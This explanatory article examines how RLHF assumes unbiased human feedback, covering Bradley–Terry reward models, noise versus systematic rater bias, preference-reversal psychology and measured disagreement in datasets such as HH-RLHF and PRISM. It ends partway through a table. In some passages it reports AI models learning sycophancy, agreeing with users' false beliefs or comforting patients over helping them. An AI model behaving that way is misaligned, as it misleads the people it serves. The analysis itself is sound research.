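# Biased human judgement and the assumption of ideal feedback in RLHF theory

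## How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it where no program can check an answer. A test suite can grade code and a proof checker can grade a formal proof, but Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) point out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that tasks such as trip planning and creative writing have no such grader, so a person has to look at the result. Developers ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict the comparisons, and then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly.

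In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, such as points in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced that reward with the judgements of a human overseer, who looked at two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and said which was better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with a design that textbooks still present as standard.

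Theorists' conclusions about what RLHF learns depend heavily on what they assume about the people making the comparisons.

### Collecting comparisons

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). For each comparison, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called the rater, picks the better one.

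Raters are often paid staff of data vendors who work from long written instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the screens they see. Many offer a graded scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie allowed. Anthropic's early work used eight points but reduced each rating to a binary signal before training, which discarded how strongly the rater preferred one answer. A rater can also prefer one answer to another when both are bad or wrong. Lambert says comparisons are useful because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. AI models now supply some of the preference data, but outsiders do not know what share they supply for the latest systems.

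### Fitting the reward model

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Raters never supply such numbers, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to picks. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 for jobs like ranking sports teams from match results. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer (the logarithm of the chance of picking it divided by the chance of picking the other) equal the difference between the two scores:

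P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If answers A and B have equal scores, raters should pick A 50% of the time. They should pick A about 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher, about 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and about 95% if it scores 3 points higher. If A scores 1 point lower, they should pick it about 27% of the time. Win rates can also be converted into score gaps, so an answer that wins 90% of its comparisons against another must score about 2.2 points higher.

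The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so scores of 1 and 0 predict the same picks as scores of 101 and 100. More generally, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) state in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the fit to the data. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers to the same prompt is identifiable, but their absolute scores are not. This does no harm, because the final step of training also depends only on gaps.

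Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. They look for the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

with the sum running over all comparisons. A comparison in which the chosen answer already scores one point higher adds 0.31 to this total. If the chosen answer scores one point lower, it adds 1.31, and training shifts the scores to bring that down. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick A over B and no other data bear on the two answers. The best-fitting gap is then log(73/27), or about 1. Economists will recognise the procedure, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as a binary logit, a workhorse of their own field.

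In practice, nobody collects a hundred judgements of the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the formula's use in reward modelling with its use in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between chatbots. Chatbot Arena had gathered 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to pool evidence across different answers that share features such as length, tone or correctness. Theorists who speak of averaging over many comparisons in RLHF are relying on this pooling.

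### Optimising the policy

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The last step changes the policy π so that its answers score highly, and subtracts a penalty as π moves away from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The weight β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting distribution. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is an approximation, and they have least reason to trust it on answers unlike any that raters saw.

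Over all possible policies the problem has an exact solution, which Chen and colleagues give as

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the starting model writes two answers equally often and the first scores one point higher, 73% of raters would prefer the first. With β = 1, the trained policy also picks the first 73% of the time when it writes one of the two. That share rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and to above 99.99% with β = 0.1. A moderate majority among raters can therefore become near certainty in the policy when the penalty weight β is small.

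Optimisation pressure is how far training or selection moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A small β means strong pressure. A developer can also apply pressure without further training through best-of-N selection, which samples N answers, scores them all and returns the top one. A larger N means more pressure. The meaning of β varies between papers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) puts 1/β in front of the penalty, so a large β there corresponds to a small β in the formula above, and other authors use β for the reliability of raters.

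Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes that expression into the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. It therefore relies on the same assumptions about raters.

### Noise, bias and the target preference

A comparison can be wrong only relative to some target preference, and theorists do not all choose the same one. Chen and colleagues assume a "ground truth reward function". Zhao and colleagues assume a utility that combines correctness, readability, style and whatever else matters. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, target the preference a person would express without cognitive bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes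 the reward model as an approximation to human preferences and sets aside the true reward because nobody observes it.

If the target preference is whatever the population of raters picks on average, a leaning that all raters share is part of the target and cannot be an error, but the same leaning can be a serious error if the target preference is for the more accurate answer.

Random error, or noise, is error with no consistent direction. Averaging over many comparisons reduces it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a clean example in the casual user who sometimes clicks without reading. If an attentive user would pick answer A with probability p, the model gives a less attentive one the probability

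1/2 + η · (p − 1/2)

where η runs from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (full attention). Let the target preference be the attentive user's, with p = 73%. A user with η = 0.5 then picks A about 62% of the time. Carelessness drags the figure towards 50% and never past it. Ten thousand picks of this kind would normally place the observed share within about one percentage point of 62%, which leaves no doubt about which answer the target preference favours.

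Unlike carelessness, systematic error, or bias, leans the same way whenever some feature is present, so averaging does not reduce it. Shapira and colleagues study raters who favour answers that agree with the user. This bias contributes to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is false or unsound. Suppose the target preference is for accuracy, and an answer that corrects the user's mistake scores one point higher on accuracy than an answer that agrees with it. Unbiased raters would pick the correction 73% of the time. If raters instead judge as if agreement were worth a bonus of 1.5 points, the correction trails by 0.5 points and wins only 38% of comparisons. Collecting ten thousand comparisons would establish the 38% very precisely, which would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

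In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain why the errors of raters who work independently need not cancel out. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward, and they propose tests for this but have not yet measured it. If such shifts are independent and centred on the target preference, they behave like extra noise. If they mostly run in one direction, averaging does not remove them, even when no rater influences any other. Correlation between raters also reduces the effective number of observations, so ten thousand comparisons may carry the information of far fewer.

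In ordinary speech, "bias" means prejudice against a social group, but its statistical sense covers any systematic error. Such prejudice certainly occurs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier work which found that raters' beliefs and identities influence which language they label toxic, and that language datasets best fit the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. If the target preference is for helpfulness, a rater who marks down an equally helpful answer because it is in dialect makes a systematic error. So does a rater who rewards bullet points, even though that error involves no social group. Horter and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they exclude stereotyping examples from their data because they consider it a social bias, not a cognitive one.

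Some papers use "bias" to mean noise. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula can arise if each answer has a fixed true score and each rater adds a personal "bias" to each score before picking the higher total. The formula follows if, for every pair of answers, the difference between a rater's two additions has a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. (A Gaussian curve gives a slightly different formula, which goes back to Thurstone in 1927.) Because the curve is always centred on zero, the additions favour no feature, so the derivation rules out bias in the statistical sense.

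### Five assumptions about raters

Most of what theorists assume about raters fits into one formula. Write u(x, y) for the score of an answer under the target preference, b(x, y) for the raters' shared leaning towards it, and F for the curve that turns gaps into probabilities:

P(A preferred to B | x) = F( u(x, A) − u(x, B) + b(x, A) − b(x, B) )

The options, with the most demanding at the top, are these.

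1. **Noiseless feedback.** Every comparison matches the target preference exactly. There is no leaning (b = 0), and F jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one answer is better.
2. **Random error only, of Bradley–Terry form.** Still b = 0, and F is the logistic curve σ.
3. **Random error only, of unknown form.** Again b = 0, but F may be any increasing curve that treats the two answers symmetrically. The better answer wins more than half the time, and nobody knows by how much.
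4. **Systematic error of known form.** Raters lean, and the theorist knows which feature they lean towards, though perhaps not how strongly.
5. **Systematic error of unknown form.** Raters lean, and nobody can say in advance towards what.

Feedback is unbiased if b = 0, even if it contains random error. Assuming unbiased feedback is much weaker than assuming noiseless feedback, though the two assumptions are easy to confuse. Consistent feedback need not satisfy either one. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent but wrong whenever the shorter one is better.

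The list does not strictly rank the assumptions by strength. A theorist who allows for a known bias may still assume logistic noise, which is a stronger assumption about the noise than leaving F open. The formula also doesn't cover every way raters can go wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports a circular component in Chatbot Arena votes that is too large to be sampling noise, and attributes such patterns to limited attention. A close vote may mean that two answers are nearly equal or that the difference between them is hard to notice, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases alike.

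Raters who differ only in taste raise another difficulty. Their disagreement is not an error until someone decides whose preference is the target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that fitting a single reward to all of them makes that decision by default.

Most RLHF papers assume random error of Bradley–Terry form. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states this as a formal assumption, and Chen and colleagues base their section on RLHF on it. Horter and colleagues say the formula is usually read as attributing every departure from the true reward to "uniform stochastic noise". Shapira and colleagues loosen the assumption for part of their analysis by letting F be any increasing symmetric curve, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Correct order is enough for best-of-N selection, but not for the penalised objective,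 where the sizes of the gaps between rewards also affect the policy.

Experiments with simulated raters have tested more kinds of error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons, starts with a perfectly rational teacher and adds errors to its choices. One version chooses with random error, one has its choices flipped at a fixed rate, and one is short-sighted, giving extra weight to the end of the clip. Short-sightedness is a systematic error of known form if the target preference weights all parts of the clip equally. The benchmark exists because earlier work had tested methods only on the ideal teacher, which *B-Pref* calls unrealistic.

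Theorists mostly assume noiseless feedback when they want to isolate some other problem. Zhao and colleagues assume unlimited data and "perfect (noiseless, unbiased) access to utility-based preference labels" to show that training on comparisons can still produce a much worse model than the best one available. The assumption doesn't weaken their argument, because a failure is more striking when the feedback is perfect. It does limit positive results, since a proof that RLHF recovers the target preference covers only the kind of raters it describes, and the guarantees in the literature mostly describe unbiased raters.

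### The objection

People err in consistent directions. Horter and colleagues open with the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

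Suppose two AI answers took opposite sides of that question, and the target preference is for the correct one. Most raters would presumably pick the wrong answer, which the usual formula cannot represent. Theorists often multiply the score gap by a rationality parameter, which runs from zero (random picks) to infinity (a rater who never errs). At every setting above zero, raters pick the better answer more than half the time. A majority for the wrong answer must therefore come from something other than noise, and a reward model fitted to such comparisons will score the wrong answer higher. Lambert lists several biases that practitioners already watch for in comparisons of AI answers, including preferences for long answers and for agreement.

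Defenders of the standard theory can reply that every model simplifies and that a small bias may do little damage. They can also define the target preference as the raters' average choice. The bias then stops being an error, but "successful" training now includes teaching a model to tell people that Linda is probably a feminist bank teller. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) challenges the theory by suggesting that the way a question is asked may partly create the preference that a rater reports. If so, there would be no settled preference for the noise to vary around. The open questions are whether human comparisons can be free of bias and, if they cannot, how much of RLHF theory still holds.

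## Whether an undistorted preference exists

Suppose a user asks an AI model about her plan to open a restaurant. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B points out an arithmetic error in her sales forecast. A rater picks A. Whether the rater made a mistake depends on how we define the target preference. It could be for the factually correct answer, the answer the rater would pick after full reflection, the answer that serves the user's long-term interest, or the answer that most people in some population would pick.

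### Four standards

By the standard of factual correctness, the rater is wrong, and anyone with a calculator can show it. Unbiased comparisons of this kind are possible, and a developer can check them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives a similar example from everyday life. Some energy suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and consumers often fail to choose the cheapest when the tariffs are complex. Economists can reasonably call that a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price, whatever the consumer thinks of them. But developers mostly use RLHF where no such ranking exists. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so factual correctness cannot define bias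 for that pair.

A population's view becomes a definite standard once someone specifies the population, the wording of the question and the rule for combining votes. A developer can then compare raters with a large random sample of that population. By this standard, a pool of raters is biased if it differs systematically from the population. The rule for combining votes matters because two developers could poll the same people, combine the votes differently and end up with different targets. Lambert cites Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness.

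The user's long-term interest is partly a matter of fact, since the restaurant will either survive or fail. But nobody knows the outcome when the rater compares the answers, and nobody ever observes what would have happened if the user had received the other one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a health assistant trained on ratings can learn to give patients what comforts them in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of their own happiness depend on whatever has their attention when they answer, so asking users years later would help only a little. A rater may well compare answers without bias by this standard, but developers can rarely confirm it.

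That leaves the rater's own view after full reflection, which is close to Horter and colleagues' target of a preference free of cognitive bias. Infante and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Hausman's definition, under which someone prefers x to y if they rank x higher after considering everything they think relevant to the value of each. This standard covers poems as well as arithmetic, and it respects the rater's own values. Its weakness is that nobody has yet made the judgement it refers to. If people already have a settled ranking that haste or confusion obscures, reflection should uncover it. But for more than fifty years, psychologists have found cases in which the ranking seems to depend on how people are asked.

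### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to rank the same bets in two ways. The bets came in pairs with nearly equal expected value. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

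If the students' choices and prices had come from one ranking, they should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Instead, 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They were not indifferent when they chose, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then checked whether random error could explain the result. In their model, each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. Fitting the model to the data gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never larger than 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. But students chose the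 safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%.

Reversals persisted when people played for real money. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and had two chances to reconsider every answer. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic published in part, chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times, yet he priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. The experimenters pressed eleven students to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing how a trader could take their points by repeatedly selling them the bet they had priced higher, swapping it for the one they had chosen, and buying that back for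 less. The other two insisted that their original answers were how they truly felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give the prize less weight. RLHF uses both formats, since some interfaces ask raters to compare two answers and others ask them to score a single answer. If raters chose A but scored B higher, a developer could not tell which format had distorted their preference, or whether they had one at all. However, the bets were chosen to be close in value, so the high rate of reversals does not carry over to pairs in which one answer is plainly better.

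Choices can be inconsistent even when the format stays the same. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, built five gambles, a to e, that ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4. Each step improved the odds by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Each gamble appeared on a card that showed the odds only as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore the odds when comparing neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the odds when comparing a with e. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks.

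One participant picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet picked e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants produced such cycles, and for five of them a statistical test rejected transitivity at the 5% level. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

Researchers still dispute what Tversky's data mean. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, attribute the dispute to his statistical analysis, which did not allow participants to have different true orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. A person whose ranking changes can produce a cycle of choices without ever holding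 circular preferences. For example, someone who ranks three answers ABC on a third of occasions, BCA on a third and CAB on a third will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and will pick B over C and C over A just as often. This person's preferences are transitive on every occasion, but there is no stable ranking for a reward model to learn.

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recount Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers shifts substantially. Raters have no such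 option in an RLHF interface that doesn't allow ties. A rater with no opinion adds only noise if they choose at random, but adds bias if something irrelevant, such as which answer appears first, consistently influences the choice.

### Do RLHF labels record preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this research undermines the usual reading of RLHF data. They say developers have worked hard on combining raters' answers but have hardly asked whether those answers are preferences. They sort answers into four categories: genuine preferences, which are stable over time and across wordings; constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot from whatever stands out; non-attitudes; and measurement artifacts, such as a score from a rater who misread the task.

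Two public datasets contain inconsistent ratings from the same person. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two near-identical items in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

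Ghafouri and colleagues then took 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and only one as a genuine preference. These cases were selected for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not show that most RLHF labels are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether an exchange gave anyone grounds for a preference.

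Raters' inconsistency affected the aggregate judgments. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Dropping highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

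Both datasets record scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's students showed that scores and comparisons can diverge widely. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than scoring them, and that stable preferences probably support judgements where one answer is clearly better. They also think developers can defensibly train on a weak preference, such as when a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts. They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks. Their case is therefore strongest for value-laden judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, and much weaker for comparisons like the one with the arithmetic mistake.

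Some disagreements would not show up in any test of consistency. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and always pick the answer that corrects the restaurant forecast. Another may take it to mean emotionally supportive and always pick the praise. Both have real preferences, but they are judging different things, so averaging their votes would not measure either preference.

### Recovering the preference by removing the errors

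Economists face a similar difficulty. They traditionally judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but when choices depend on irrelevant details, it is unclear which choices should count. Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, an approach Infante and colleagues call preference purification.

Bernheim and Rangel developed a closely related method in papers of 2007 and 2009. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the method separates the objects a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not count. In a cafeteria, the dishes are objects and their positions on the counter are ancillary conditions. The economist records a preference for fruit over cake if a person picks fruit wherever the two stand, and leaves the pair unranked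 if the pick changes with their positions. To rank more pairs, the economist may discard choices made under conditions that impaired the person's attention or ability to process information, and check whether the remaining choices are consistent.

The method transfers easily to RLHF when the suspected influence is external to the answers, such as the order in which they appear. A developer can show each pair in both orders and keep only the choices that stay the same. The method works less well when the influence is a property of the answer itself, such as its length. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, the developer must decide on other grounds whether that preference is a taste or a mistake.

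Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each person has an inner rational agent with orderly preferences, which a faulty psychological shell distorts. In an experiment they use as an illustration, students who had received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

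Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. In every other respect he is like Joe, an ordinary man who tends to take whatever dish is most prominent. Perfect reasoning gives SuperReasoner no obvious reason to want cream cake more or less, so its position in the display might still affect whether he chooses it. If it does, removing Joe's errors would not uncover a preference that is independent of the display. Infante and colleagues add that economists have not explained what kind of reasoning would produce the consistent preferences they hope to recover.

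The best reply is that purification needs no inner agent. An observer can ask what a person would prefer if her attitudes fitted together, without claiming that any mechanism in her head has already worked this out. For example, if a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets every binge, an observer can call the binges a mistake by her own concerns and beliefs. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) give this reply some support in *'On the Econ within'*, their answer to Hausman, where they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

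This reply makes the reflective standard workable for some comparisons but not others. A rater who wants the restaurant owner to have sound figures, but chose the praise because he missed the arithmetic mistake, has erred by his own standard. A developer could check by pointing out the mistake and asking again. Requiring attitudes to fit together helps much less with the mug, because the requirement implies a single price but doesn't determine which one. It may not determine any preference between two goldfish poems, in which case a biased comparison has no undistorted preference to depart from. Asking again may also influence the answer. When six of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students changed their answers under mild pressure, the interviewer may have uncovered a preference or helped to create one. Even where a settled preference exists, comparisons alone may not reveal it.

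### Random error that looks like bias

Some apparent biases may come from nothing more than a noisy memory. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate how likely an event is by recalling past episodes and counting those in which it happened. Each episode in memory carries a marker, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The person misreads any marker with probability d, and is as likely to misread a 1 as a 0. If the event happened in a proportion P of the episodes, the person correctly counts a share 1 − d of those and wrongly counts a share d of the rest. The average estimate is therefore

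P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

When d, the chance of misreading a 0 as a 1 or a 1 as a 0, is 10%, the average estimate is 14% for an event whose true probability is 5%, and 86% for one at 95%. The average is accurate only for an event at exactly 50%. Psychologists call this bias towards the middle conservatism, and averaging over more people with the same d does not remove it. Misreadings are equally likely in both directions, but a rare event has many more 0s to misread than 1s, so the errors do not cancel.

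The same noise makes the estimates for an event's n separate possibilities add up to more than the estimate for the whole event, by (n − 1)d on average. With four possibilities and d = 10%, the excess is 30 percentage points. A rater who adds up the risks in an answer that lists four ways for a restaurant to fail could therefore be more worried than one who reads a single overall risk, even with no preference for lists.

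Costello and Watts tested their theory with a sum in which the distortions should disappear. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In their model, noise adds d to each of the four estimates and shrinks the true probabilities by the same factor. Two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the d's cancel and the sum should still average zero. In experiments, people's sums were very close to what probability theory requires, even though their individual estimates were biased. If people were using rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory, we would have no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

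The theory is less convincing on the Linda problem. When two estimates are close, noise will sometimes put "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", but in the basic model this happens at most half the time. Tversky and Kahneman found error rates above 80% in some versions. Costello and Watts attribute the excess to confusing features of the task, and point out that rates fell to between 10% and 50% when experimenters used bets or offered clearer options. Equal, symmetric noise therefore cannot by itself explain why a large majority would choose the wrong answer.

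Unequal noise could make a rater tend to prefer the worse answer. Costello and Watts note that the 50% limit disappears if memory is less reliable for one event than for the other. Suppose a rater picks whichever answer seems less likely to contain an error. Answer A has a 20% chance of containing one, but the rater remembers its subject poorly (d = 25%). Answer B has a 30% chance, and its subject is familiar (d = 5%). The rater's average estimates are 35% for A and 32% for B, so the rater will tend to pick B, the worse answer.

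Whether an error counts as noise or bias therefore depends on where it is measured. The rater's memory contains only random error, but the comparisons contain systematic error, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. A theorist cannot assume that feedback is unbiased just because the raters' thinking is noisy and free of prejudice. The cause still matters for fixing the problem, because reference material would help a rater with a poor memory more than a warning about prejudice would.

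Costello and Watts's arithmetic also suggests that random noise could explain the 13-point gap in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because less consistent raters are more permissive. But on a scale that stops at 0 and 100, random misjudgement tends to pull ratings of very harmful prompts down towards the middle. If most of the prompts deserve high ratings, noisier raters will look more permissive even if they aren't. Ratings of harmless prompts could separate the two explanations, because noise should push those ratings up and a permissive leaning should push them down.

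## Biases measured in human comparisons of AI answers

### Agreement between raters

People who judge AI answers often disagree with each other. Much of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 and that many alignment researchers have used since. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, some for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and Anthropic largely left them to decide what those words meant. For *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three people relabel 160 of the comparisons. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4). The sample deliberately included many doubtful labels, so these figures may not hold for the whole dataset.

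The crowdworkers' choices are also hard to predict. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicts about 72% of them correctly, according to figures from Anthropic's original work cited in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Some of the errors must come from the reward model itself, but a model of that size would presumably do better if every choice followed one clear standard.

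Raters agree more when the question is narrow. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected five sets of judgements on each of 200 pairs of answers, asking whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. On a scale that corrects for chance, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes more work to check than a refusal.

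None of these figures can show whether raters are biased, because different causes can produce the same rate of agreement. Suppose 70% of raters pick answer A over answer B. Perhaps they all prefer A, and 30% chose B by mistake. Perhaps 70% like A's style and 30% like B's. Perhaps the target preference is for the more accurate answer, which is B, but A's confident tone swayed most raters. In each case, two raters chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

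Asking the same people again would help distinguish careless mistakes from settled preferences, because only careless raters would often change their picks. It would do little to expose a bias toward a persuasive tone, which would probably persuade the same person again. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias either, because if the tone persuaded every rater, they would all agree on the wrong answer. To find a bias, researchers have to check the picks against an outside standard, or change one feature of an answer and see whether the picks change.

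### A committee of reward models

Yeh and colleagues checked the HH-RLHF labels against eight other reward models that scored highly on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Each model scored both answers in every comparison, and it agreed with the crowdworker if it gave the chosen answer the higher score. All eight agreed with 37.1% of the labels, four to seven agreed with 37.2%, one to three agreed with 18.7%, and none agreed with 7.1%. For more than 25% of the labels, then, at most three of the eight models agreed with the crowdworker. This share was 21% for helpfulness and 39% for harmlessness.

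Chance does not explain the labels that all eight opposed, because eight independent coin tosses would all go against a label only 0.4% of the time. Some of these labels look plainly wrong. In one comparison, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker preferred an answer that suggests asking the dog over one that suggests a dog bed and toys.

The three new annotators helped to explain the remaining doubtful labels. Unlike the original crowdworkers, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad, and they wrote down their reasons. Yeh and colleagues then sorted the cases by hand. Where most of the annotators and all eight reward models contradicted the original label, 64% of cases were simple labelling mistakes. Where the annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% were. Most of those disagreements arose because the question was a matter of taste (28%),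 because people judged by different criteria (29%), or because they differed on how good an answer had to be (37%). Many harmlessness comparisons offered two bad answers, and a forced choice between them is weak evidence of what the rater values.

Yeh and colleagues call the eight models "gold" reward models, which overstates what they can show. The models learned from preference data, so they may share the crowdworkers' biases. If both favour confident answers, the models will agree with a label that rewards confidence over accuracy. The models may also have biases of their own, in which case some of the labels they disagree with are right. The eight models' judgements are unlikely to be independent, and none of the models can rate two answers as tied. The test is a reasonable way to find suspicious labels, but it does not show which features raters favour, or whether their mistakes are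 systematic.

### Assertive wording

Hosking and colleagues varied how confident answers sounded and tested whether people still noticed the errors. They asked five language models to answer how-to questions, write product descriptions from specifications, and summarise news articles. They instructed the models to write some answers cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The experiment, including a parallel test of simple and complex language, covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations.

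Telling a model to sound confident could also make it less accurate, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
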